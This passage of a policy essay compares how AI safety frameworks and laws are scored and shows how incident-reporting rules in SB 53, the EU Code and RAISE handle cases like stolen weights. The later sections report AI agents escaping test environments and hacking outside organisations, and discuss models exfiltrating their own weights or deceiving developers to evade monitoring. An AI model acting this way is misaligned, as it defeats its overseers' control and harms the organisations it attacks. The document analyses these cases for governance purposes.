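The study's standard is deliberately high, so 18 percent doesn't mean that a typical company does 18 percent of what is necessary. The marks measure whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company could score well with thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasons for their marks, so readers can check G42's. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained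 the pause commitment that the company dropped in February 2026.

### Adapting a company rubric to laws

Stelling and colleagues note that some of their criteria resemble provisions of the EU Code and suggest that later work could align the two. A rubric for laws would need several changes. The most basic is that the coder would mark the legal duty to make a promise, and any limit on its content, instead of the promise a company makes in its framework. For capability thresholds, for instance, the coder would check whether the law requires Meta to define them and what stops the company from defining them badly, rather than whether Meta has defined any.

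As with word counts, coders have to check the subject of "may" before they mark it down. "We may pause training" is a weak promise, but "The Commission may restrict the model" gives the Commission power over the company, which makes the regime stricter.

SaferAI's rubric has no marks for scope or force because the frameworks it scores didn't differ in either. Each covers one company, and all twelve were voluntary policies when the companies wrote them. Laws vary a lot in both, so an analyst who applied the 65 criteria to them unchanged would give no credit for fines or for covering smaller developers. The highest marks would also need new wording, because terms such as "mastery" and "exemplary" describe how well a company has done its work and mean little when applied to a statute.

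The analyst also has to decide what counts as one text. Scored alone, Article 55 of the AI Act would get zero on most of the 65 criteria, since it has no provisions on risk officers or internal audit, while the EU Code would score far higher. But the two belong to one regime, so the analyst should score them together, or at least tell readers that Article 55 scores low because the EU put the detail in the Code.

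### Legal force as a separate score

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) presents a rubric designed from the start for laws and policies. It covers everything a government has adopted by a stated date, including statutes, strategies, budgets and guidance. The rubric has 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights and economic impact. Each criterion has one or more sub-criteria, which coders score from 1 to 5 using written anchors. They choose the highest anchor that the evidence supports as a whole and cite the provision. The researchers haven't yet scored any country in full, so it isn't yet clear how well the rubric works in practice.

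One of its better ideas is the "not scorable" mark. A coder gives a 1 only after a defined search has found no provision. If the search is inconclusive, perhaps because the guidance exists only in a language nobody on the team reads, the coder leaves the item out and spreads its weight across the other items. Suppose a criterion has four sub-criteria, and three of them score 4, 4 and 1. Leaving out the fourth gives an average of 3. Entering a 1 for it would give 2.5, lowering the country's score on that criterion by half a point just because nobody on the team could read the guidance.

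Legal force has its own sub-criterion, numbered 8.4. The EU AI Act would get a 5 and Singapore's voluntary guidance a 2, however detailed the guidance is. Keeping the two apart is sensible, but the default weights make the difference almost vanish. Prabhakar and colleagues divide the weight equally at every level, so sub-criterion 8.4 gets a quarter of one criterion, which is a sixth of one category, which is a fifth of the total:

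1/4 × 1/6 × 1/5 = 1/120, or about 0.8 percent

The three-point gap between the EU and Singapore therefore moves the overall score by 3/120, or 0.025 points on a five-point scale. An implementation plan counts four times as much as legal status because it is the only sub-criterion under its heading. The researchers chose equal weights so that an evaluator couldn't adjust them to favour a country. The result still isn't neutral, because the number of items under each heading determines how much each item counts.

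Whether a text is binding also affects its scores through the anchors for items other than 8.4. A policy that encourages independent audits without requiring them gets a 2 for audits, even if it describes them in great detail. Human oversight is scored the same way. A voluntary text therefore loses marks for being voluntary on several items, and it would be hard to work out how many marks.

The anchors for 8.4 would need finer steps for AI safety codes. A voluntary code of conduct with "no direct legal enforceability" gets a 2, and the EU Code and the Seoul commitments both seem to fit that description even though they differ in force. The rubric is for whole countries, though, and a coder would normally read the Code together with the AI Act.

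### Tiers that require set combinations

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assesses how prepared 24 countries are to deal with risks from frontier AI. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether a law requires companies to report AI incidents. The questions are grouped into 22 indicators, and each country receives a tier on each indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. The report uses no averages, and the tier depends on which questions get a yes rather than on the number of yeses.

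The indicator for incident reporting shows how this works. Its six questions cover an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, coverage of near misses, arrangements for sharing information, a record of handling actual incidents, and an official response to incidents listed in public databases. The conditions are:

| Tier | What the country needs |
|---|---|
| S | Channel, duty, sharing and handling record, plus near misses or official responses |
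| A | Channel, duty and handling record |
| B | Any one of channel, duty or sharing; or both a handling record and official responses |
| C | A handling record or official responses |
| D | None of the above |

A country with a channel, a duty and a record of handling an incident has three yeses and gets an A. One with a channel, a duty, sharing arrangements and near-miss coverage, but no such record, gets a B despite having four. A simple count would reverse that order. The first country ranks higher because it has used its system, which is a reasonable judgement that readers can see and dispute. Only about a quarter of the 24 countries reached S or A on this indicator, compared with about two-thirds on setting standards.

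However, grades based on set combinations of conditions are only as good as the conditions. For laws and policies, a country can get an A with one item from a list of rules and one example of regulatory action. The rule can be a bill merely submitted to the legislature, and the action can be a regulatory meeting about a particular product. A country with a submitted bill and one such meeting would get an A, while a country with a comprehensive AI law in force but no recorded action yet against any product would get a B.

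The World Internet Conference also treats missing evidence differently from Prabhakar and colleagues. A "no" means that the researchers found nothing in the listed sources, and the report warns that the arrangement may still exist. The tiers don't distinguish between undisclosed and absent arrangements, so a secretive government and an inactive one can both get a D. The report sensibly gives no overall scores or rankings.

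In a comparison of safety codes, tiers would suit duties whose parts are worth little separately. For example, a text might get the top tier on risk acceptance only if it includes a stop rule and requires that someone outside the company learn the result, so extra paperwork could not make up for a missing stop rule.

### Weights and averages

Economists debated how to score environmental policy years before anyone tried to score AI laws. In 2014 Enrico Botta and Tomasz Koźluk of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published an index of environmental policy stringency. It runs from 0 to 6, and a higher score means a country's policies make polluting more costly. The index combines instruments such as carbon taxes, emission limits and support for clean energy, and gives market-based instruments as a group the same weight as all the others. The cut-offs between scores are based on how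 policies are distributed across the countries and years in the data.

With that method, no one has to decide in the abstract what a strict carbon tax is, but every score depends on what else is in the sample. If an analyst scored AI texts this way and then added a much stricter one, the cut-offs could move and SB 53's score could fall even though the law hadn't changed. Scoring against written anchors avoids this problem.

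Claire Brunel and Arik Levinson, who reviewed ways of measuring environmental stringency, argued that regulation has too many dimensions for one number to capture, since a country may be strict about sulphur and lax about water. Critics also often complain that an index of written policies captures little about enforcement. There was also a dispute about whether subsidies belonged in the index, since a subsidy for solar panels doesn't make burning coal more expensive the way a tax does. A 2022 update moved support for clean technology into its own group.

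All of these criticisms apply to AI texts, which are also harder to measure. A carbon tax has a natural unit, euros per tonne, but a requirement such as "adequate cybersecurity" has none, so scoring it depends on judgement from the start.

An invented example shows how much the weights and the method of averaging matter. Text A is a broad and demanding voluntary code, and Text B is a narrow statute with real penalties. All marks run from 0 to 1. The third component measures *limits* on discretion, so that a higher mark always means a stricter text.

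| Component | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Demand | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Limits on discretion | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Force | 0.2 | 0.9 |

| Method | Text A | Text B | Stricter text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.60 | 0.575 | A |
| Average with force counted twice | 0.52 | 0.64 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.54 | B |
| Average without force | 0.73 | 0.47 | A |

For the second row, A's total is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.6, which gives 0.52 when divided by five. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four marks. That product is 0.072 for A and 0.0864 for B, so B comes out slightly ahead. A very low mark, such as A's 0.2 for force, lowers a geometric mean much more than a simple average.

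Small changes to the weights or marks can reverse or erase A's lead in the first result. With equal weights, force counts for 25 percent of the score. If it counted for 28 percent and the other three components shared the rest equally, B would lead. Lowering any one of A's marks by 0.1 would produce a tie, and two careful coders could easily differ by that much. "A is stricter than B" would also be a poor summary of the table because A's requirements are more demanding and cover more companies, while B is much easier to enforce. Which one a reader should call stricter depends on what the reader wants to know.

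The choice between the two kinds of average depends on whether a strength can make up for a weakness. In a simple average with equal weights, an extra 0.1 on scope fully offsets a loss of 0.1 on force. A geometric mean limits this offsetting but, as with multiplying by force, a zero on any component makes the whole score zero. For some criteria where two practices serve the same purpose, SaferAI instead takes the higher of the two marks, so a company isn't penalised for choosing one over the other.

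Analysts should choose the weights before they see the marks. Prabhakar and colleagues require anyone who uses custom weights to declare and justify them in advance, and to also report the result under the default weights. This would be a good rule for any index.

Some rankings don't depend on the weights, and these are worth looking for first. In SaferAI's table, OpenAI scores higher than Meta in all four groups, so no weighting of the groups could put Meta ahead. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI does depend on the weights, because OpenAI scores higher on identification and analysis. Counting identification twice would put OpenAI first, by 33.0 to 32.6.

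### Whether two coders agree

Even with good anchors, a score may reflect the habits of the person who gave it. The standard test is to have two people code the same provisions independently and see how often they agree. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects that rate for chance agreement.

Suppose two coders read 100 provisions and decide for each one whether the provider sets the required level itself:

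| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| First coder: no | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 35 = 75 provisions, or 0.75. But the first coder answers yes 55 percent of the time and the second 50 percent. If each had answered at random at those rates, they would both have said yes in 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275 of cases and both said no in 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225, so they would have agreed half the time anyway. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that they covered:

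kappa = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.5 is "moderate", but it would be too low to support a ranking of texts whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

Raw agreement can greatly overstate reliability when nearly every answer is the same. Suppose two coders judge whether each of 100 provisions mentions risk. Both say yes to 85 and no to five, and they disagree on the other ten, with each coder saying yes to five of those. They agree 90 percent of the time. But each says yes to 90 provisions, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Coders who agree 90 percent of the time on an easy question may therefore be less reliable than coders who agree 75 percent of the time on a hard one.

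For marks from 1 to 5, a weighted kappa treats a disagreement between 3 and 4 as less serious than one between 1 and 5. With linear weights, the smaller disagreement counts a quarter as much as the larger, and with quadratic weights it counts a sixteenth as much. Quadratic weights usually give a higher kappa when coders differ by one step, so a study has to report which weights it used. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend weighted kappa and ask studies to report this.

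They also insist that the calculation come before the coders discuss their differences. SaferAI instead had one researcher give the first marks for three of the groups and a second do governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the marks until few disagreements remained. This probably improved the marks, but it can't show how much the four would have disagreed working alone. The World Internet Conference had researchers review the evidence behind each judgement, and its account of the method likewise gives no agreement statistic.

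Disagreements between coders can help identify unclear anchors. In the example, it would be worth listing the 25 provisions on which the coders disagreed. If most contain "as appropriate", the anchor for that phrase is unclear. The coders should then rewrite the anchor and test it on provisions they haven't yet seen, because agreement on the same 25 would mostly reflect their memory of the discussion.

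High agreement between coders doesn't prove that their marks are right. Two coders who relied on CSIS's table would agree, wrongly, that Illinois gives companies 15 days to report an incident.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

These choices can change which company ranks higher, as they do for Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead, by 21 percent to 20. AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies on safety, puts Google DeepMind far ahead, by 20 percent to 5, according to Stelling and colleagues. In the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gives Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+, with averages of 2.01 and 1.32 out of 4.3.

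Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each index measures. Theirs covers only written frameworks, while the others also give credit for things like safety research and the reports companies publish with their models. In the frameworks, they found that Meta explains in more detail how a model could lead to a catastrophe and how it will watch for new risks after release. Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

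This explains much of the gap, but not all of it. The AI Safety Index grades safety frameworks separately, based on the same four groups of practices that SaferAI uses, and Google DeepMind still gets a higher grade than Meta, a C to Meta's C−. Timing may be part of the reason, since the index used evidence up to June 2026 and SaferAI's assessment closed earlier.

The two indices also seem to be based on different versions of Google's framework. Version 2.0 named the internal councils that would review the company's decisions. Version 3.0 replaced the names with a reference to an "appropriate governance function", and SaferAI took marks off for the change. A 2025 evidence sheet from the Future of Life Institute lists version 3.0 at the top of Google DeepMind's column, but several of the governance cells contain the councils from version 2.0, labelled as version 2.0. Reviewers who relied on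 the sheet would have had reason to give the company more credit for governance than SaferAI did. It isn't clear whether the 2026 reviewers saw the same entries.

Weights also affect the index's grades. Each of its seven expert reviewers decides how much the indicators within a domain should count, then gives a grade. The institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. An average of 2.0 could mean that all seven gave a C, or that three gave an A, one gave a C and three gave an F. Readers can't distinguish between these cases, so they can't judge how firm the ranking is.

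SaferAI's ranking of the two companies also depends on how the categories are weighted. In its published scores, Meta leads Google DeepMind by 1 point on identification, 6 on analysis and 3 on governance, and trails by 7 on treatment. Without governance, the two companies tie on the rounded figures. If treatment counts twice, Google DeepMind leads by 21.8 to 21.0. SaferAI's own scores therefore put Google DeepMind first for someone who cares most about safeguards and Meta first for someone who cares most about how clearly a company defines its risks.

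The two companies scored 15 and 12 percent on governance, both below the median of 20 percent. Neither company's framework contained much about audits or board oversight, whichever company an index ranks higher.

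## Checking a comparison against a minimal provider and real incidents

Two coders can agree on every mark and still be wrong about how much a text constrains companies. Two checks can catch this mistake. The first is to work out what the least careful provider could do and still comply. The second is to take incidents, real or invented, and identify which texts would have required a report.

### The least a provider could do under SB 53

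Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, applies the first check in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. It argues that the law would let a large company publish a framework amounting to "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". The act also would not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. ARI calls SB 53 a good first step, but objects to using it as a federal standard because it lacks a sufficiency requirement, a rule that a framework has to be good enough.

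The claim about the framework is slightly too strong if taken literally. The statute's text in AGORA defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a page announcing that the company does nothing would contain no protocols. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and courts are to interpret the act liberally. Several of the ten required topics also assume some activity. For example, a company must describe how it bases mitigations on its assessments, which it can hardly do if it makes none.

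But a company could meet these requirements with very little. Suppose its framework contained these entries, and similar ones for the remaining topics:

- **Thresholds:** A model counts as dangerous if it can plan and carry out a mass-casualty attack with no human help.
- **Assessment:** One employee tests for this in the week before release.
- **Mitigations:** If a model reaches the threshold, the head of research decides which safeguards are worth their cost.
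- **Outside assessors:** The company does not currently use any.
- **Security:** Staff need a password to reach unreleased model weights.
- **Internal use:** The head of research reviews it once a year.

Each entry describes an approach, and the company could easily follow all of them. If a model reached the threshold, the head of research could decide that no safeguard was worth adopting. To challenge this framework, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that words such as "protocols" and "mitigate" imply some minimum quality. The statute only requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, which counts against that reading. ARI is therefore right in substance. SB 53 requires a company to have a process and follow it, but doesn't require the process to be good.

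ARI contrasts SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it. The governor's amendments removed the stricter standards, so a thin framework might now comply in New York too, though it might need more detail.

### Replies to the argument

Some defenders of SB 53 accept that companies will design their own practices. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design the practices and disclose the evidence because they have much of the expertise, and government bodies check their claims. On this reasoning, even a bare framework would be useful, because legislators would learn from it that they needed to set a minimum.

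According to the Carnegie report, one of the choices California faces in implementing the law is how detailed frameworks should be, which suggests that the statute leaves the question open. It isn't clear who would decide. The act lets the Office of Emergency Services make regulations recognising equivalent federal reporting rules, but it gives no office an express power to set standards for frameworks. The report is also not an independent assessment of the approach, since one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the state policy report that first proposed that approach.

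Another reply is that companies are liable for false statements. SB 53 bans misleading statements, so a company can't legally claim to do a lot while doing little. But the ban has much less effect on the invented framework, which accurately describes how little the company does.

Whistleblowers could help more. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. A large developer must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, update them monthly on any investigation and share the reports with its directors and officers every quarter. But an attorney general who learned of a danger this way might find no breach of the act to sue over.

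The whistleblower protection also depends partly on how the company organises its work, and in the invented example perhaps two people have jobs that qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. According to METR, general California law protects all employees in the state who report breaches of the act, but a company that promises very little has few commitments it could breach.

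Public scrutiny has the same weakness. In September 2026, the Midas Project, which had earlier complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could make this accusation because OpenAI had made the commitment. Outsiders would criticize a company with a bare framework for the framework itself, but they would have little to compare with its later conduct.

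These replies show that a bare framework would be embarrassing and might lead to a lawsuit or a stricter law, but the act still doesn't require a framework to be sufficient. The act leaves existing legal rights in place, so someone harmed by a careless company might still be able to sue under other laws.

### The same provider under the EU Code and ISO/IEC 42001

The least careful provider might refuse to sign the EU Code. The minimum it had to do would then depend on which alternative measures the Commission accepted under Article 55.

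A signatory could not use the invented framework. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires security that can withstand outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and a major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. A password would not stop such attackers. The signatory must also estimate when its models will pass the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and check at least once a year whether it has followed its framework. The Code tells readers to interpret every measure in light of the Code's aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, which makes a narrow reading harder to defend.

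The signatory could still set very high limits on acceptable risk, give the AI Office a weak justification for them, and publish nothing, arguing that publication wasn't necessary. The Code therefore requires much more work than SB 53, but the AI Office would have to set any firm limit on risk, and the public might see less.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the easiest option for a company seeking a certificate is to leave its frontier model outside the scope and certify a customer-service chatbot. If it included the frontier model, it could score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, as in the ransomware example, but accept any risk whose scores multiply to 20 or less. Only one of the 25 combinations, 5 × 5, would exceed that limit, and the standard doesn't require a stricter one.

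| Text | The least a large provider must do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish and follow some process on ten topics | Decide that no safeguard is worth its cost |
| EU Code, if it signs | Assess the risks fully, meet the security minimum, normally use outside evaluators and give the AI Office its reasons | Propose a high level of acceptable risk and publish little |
| Article 55, if it doesn't sign | Meet four broad duties in a way the Commission accepts | Propose its own methods |
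| ISO/IEC 42001, if it wants a certificate | Run, record and repeat a consistent process | Leave its frontier model out |

The Code lets signatories rely on international standards only as far as those standards cover the Code's provisions. A certificate for the chatbot would therefore do almost nothing to show that a signatory's frontier model complies.

This check shows what a text requires, which may be much less than what companies do. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Companies can have mixed motives for such requests, since a stricter law would also bind their rivals.

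### Reporting triggers and deadlines

Incident reporting suits the second check because each text sets a deadline and a trigger, which determines whether an event must be reported. A comparison that records only the deadline can get the ranking badly wrong.

| Text | What the provider must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
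| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| EU Code | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE, from 2027 | Critical safety incidents, as in SB 53 | 72 hours, or 24 hours on the same condition |
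| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours on the same condition |

The Illinois deadline is the one that CSIS published as 15 days. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
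- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless an evaluation was designed to elicit this behaviour

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the final RAISE Act adopts California's definition. The Illinois act probably does too, since it comes from the same template.

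The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents that pose an imminent danger, so urgency alone doesn't make an event reportable if it fits none of the four kinds of critical safety incident.

Deadlines also depend on when a provider learns of an event. Under the Code, the period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and the signatory must report even suspected involvement if it is reasonably likely. It must also look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. SB 53's 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the act lets the developer decide in its own framework how hard to look.

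A provider that monitors badly may therefore have less to report in California. Even good automated monitoring wouldn't be enough on its own. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Many of those incidents may have been ordinary service faults, so the share could be quite different for dangerous ones.

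### Ten incidents and four design patterns

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether reporting criteria detect the incidents they are meant to detect. They started with 27 possible criteria, drawn from AI regulation, incident databases and older systems in fields such as public health, finance and aviation. They reduced these to eight questions:

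1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Is the incident in scope?
3. Does it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights or loss of the developer's control? If so, it needs immediate escalation, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents?
5. What kind of harm has happened, and how severe is it?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
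7. Has it caused permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

Gomez and colleagues then worked through ten documented incidents, asking at each step what evidence would have been available. They also varied the facts to see when the answer changed. Five incidents called for international escalation, including a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign and a Russian influence operation. Two called for a lower-level alert. The other three needed no international response. One of these was an alleged poison plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

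These results don't show that SB 53 or the EU Code would have caught five of the ten, because Gomez and colleagues ran the incidents through their own criteria. They used what they learned to identify four design patterns in existing rules that lead to missed incidents:

| Pattern | Example | How another field handles it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule waits for confirmed harm | A developer sees that someone has stolen its weights but can't see what the thief does with them | Countries must notify the World Health Organization of any smallpox case |
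| The rule judges each incident alone | At its peak, xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, each of which might seem too minor to report | EU financial rules combine IT incidents with the same root cause |
| Nobody can readily test the threshold | A developer can't easily tell from its data whether a model has infringed a fundamental right | The same financial rules use figures such as 100,000 affected clients |
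| The rule expects a single event | About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Financial firms escalate when fraud losses exceed a set tolerance |

The pattern of waiting for harm is the easiest to verify because it appears in the wording of the laws. The evidence for counting incidents together is less firm. The deepfake images and the psychological harm both reached the top category, which required a severity of at least four out of five. Neither incident scored four in any single category of harm, so their placement depended on how the assessors judged the combined harm. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge it differently.

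### Stolen weights and no known injury

Suppose a company learns on 1 March 2027 that criminals have copied the weights of a frontier model it sells in Europe and the United States. It doesn't know of anyone who has been hurt.

The EU Code explicitly lists this event among serious cybersecurity breaches, as "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which covers both theft by outsiders and a model copying itself out. The company must send the AI Office a first report by 6 March with the dates, the chain of events, any harm and how the company responded. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

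California requires no report, because under SB 53 the theft counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The other three kinds of incident don't fit either, because the model didn't cause the theft. New York uses the same definition, so it requires no report, and Illinois probably doesn't either. If New York and Illinois had required one, their 72-hour deadline would have been 4 March, two days before the Code's.

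Gomez and colleagues slightly misstate California's rule when they describe weight theft as reportable if it leads to "death, bodily injury, or property damage". Property damage appears in the definition that helps determine which employees the act protects as whistleblowers, but not in the definition for reporting. The reporting rule is narrower than they thought, which strengthens their criticism of rules that apply only after harm. They also call California's deception clause the only current trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm, but they don't discuss the Code's five-day rule.

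The result under California's act could change with the facts. If the model had deceived the company to copy itself out, the deception clause might apply. A lawyer might also argue that weights worth more than $1 billion are lost property, since the act counts intangible property. But the company would still have its own copy, and the act excludes falls in share value. If the company had promised in its framework to report every theft of weights, failing to report this one would break the law.

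How the Code applies is also open to dispute. Its glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties. A company could argue that a theft with no known harm is only a near miss, which the Code doesn't require it to report separately. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the Code's open questions.

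The stronger reading is that the company must report the theft. The Code lists weight theft separately from death and serious harm and gives it its own deadline, which would have little purpose if a theft also had to cause one of those harms to be reportable. The theft itself might also count as serious harm to property. The AI Office could settle the matter with guidance.

### The agent incidents of July 2026

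ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack* (22 July 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken out of a test and attacked another company. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (31 July 2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had left a test and hacked three organisations. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reported that Meta had disclosed a similar breakout.

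Schwab and colleagues add that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents in ten evaluation runs. They date the institute's account to July, but Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI Agents Implicated in New Security Breaches* (2026) dates the disclosure to 4 August.

SB 53 was in force, but the state said the OpenAI incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This fits the law's wording, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nothing suggests harm near the level of a catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether the deception clause applied. The clause excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, but a test of hacking skill may have a different purpose. Even then, the models would need to have deceived OpenAI and shown a materially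 higher catastrophic risk.

Constantin reports that OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to frontier models in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The monitoring requirement matters more for reporting. SB 53 already covers some incidents inside a company, and its reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use. Covering more models under test would not make a hack like this one reportable if the law still required an injury.

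RAISE and SB 315 did not apply because neither takes effect until January 2027. New York's definition would probably have led to the same result as California's, but with a shorter deadline.

The EU Code is the most likely of the four texts to have required a report. It gives signatories five days to report serious cyberattacks involving their models and covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". But if the models were unreleased, the company could argue that the AI Act's exclusion for research and prototyping applied and that it had nothing to report. That argument would be much weaker if the models were already on the EU market. The same dispute applies to the investigations that the Commission is reportedly preparing. Meta had not signed the Code, so the five-day rule did not apply to it directly.

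The public learned of the OpenAI hack because the company chose to disclose it. An analyst who judged SB 53 by how much the public learned would credit the law with a disclosure it didn't require.

### Shorter deadlines and fewer events

Five invented events show how a text with short deadlines can require fewer reports. In each event, a signatory of the Code sells the model in the EU, and all three state laws are in force. The New York column also applies to Illinois if the two states' definitions match.

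| Event | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals copy a model's weights, with no known injury | 5 days, on the stronger reading | No report | No report |
| One person dies after following a chatbot's dangerous advice | 10 days | No report | No report |
| A model acting alone shuts a port, causing $300 million in damage and no injuries | 2 or 5 days | No report | No report |
| A model hides its actions from its developer, sharply raising the risk of a catastrophe, but does no harm | No clear trigger | 15 days | 72 hours |
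| Someone uses stolen weights in an attack that injures one person | 5 days | 15 days | 72 hours |

The Code requires reports of four of the five events, and the state laws require reports of two. When both the Code and New York's law require a report, New York's deadline is two days shorter. An index that scored only deadlines would therefore rank New York above the Code, even though regulators would learn of twice as many of these events under the Code.

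The state laws cover a model deceiving its developer, which the Code may not. Such deception has done no harm yet, so the Code seems to treat it as a warning sign. The signatory might still have to update its report on the model and send the update to the AI Office, but only within a "reasonable" time. For someone who worries most about loss of control, this row could matter more than several others.

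### Chosen cases, disputed readings and regulators

Whoever picks the events can largely decide the result. If the table listed five deceptive models, the state laws would catch all five and the Code perhaps none. Analysts can reduce this problem by settling the list of events before they read the triggers and by publishing every result. They could also draw incidents at random from a public source such as the AI Incident Database, which recorded 362 in 2025, according to Schwab and colleagues. But the worst events are rare, so a random sample might include no stolen weights.

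The analyst also chooses the minimal provider. Another analyst might invent a cruder framework that a court would reject, or a cleverer one that looks respectable but commits the provider to just as little.

When a reading is open to dispute, the analyst can work out the result under each reading. If the AI Office decided that weight theft without harm was not reportable, the Code would require reports of three of the five events instead of four, which is still more than the state laws would. The result for the July incidents depends more on interpretation, because one disputed exclusion determines whether the Code required a report or no text did.

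Neither check can show what regulators will accept. California's answer about the OpenAI hack concerns a single event. No court has ruled on how little a framework can contain under SB 53, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce the duties behind the Code for only four months. According to the Carnegie report, California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incident information.

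From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly anonymised information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders won't be able to check how the office classified them. Companies have no duty to report events below the threshold, so the yearly figures may also omit many of these.
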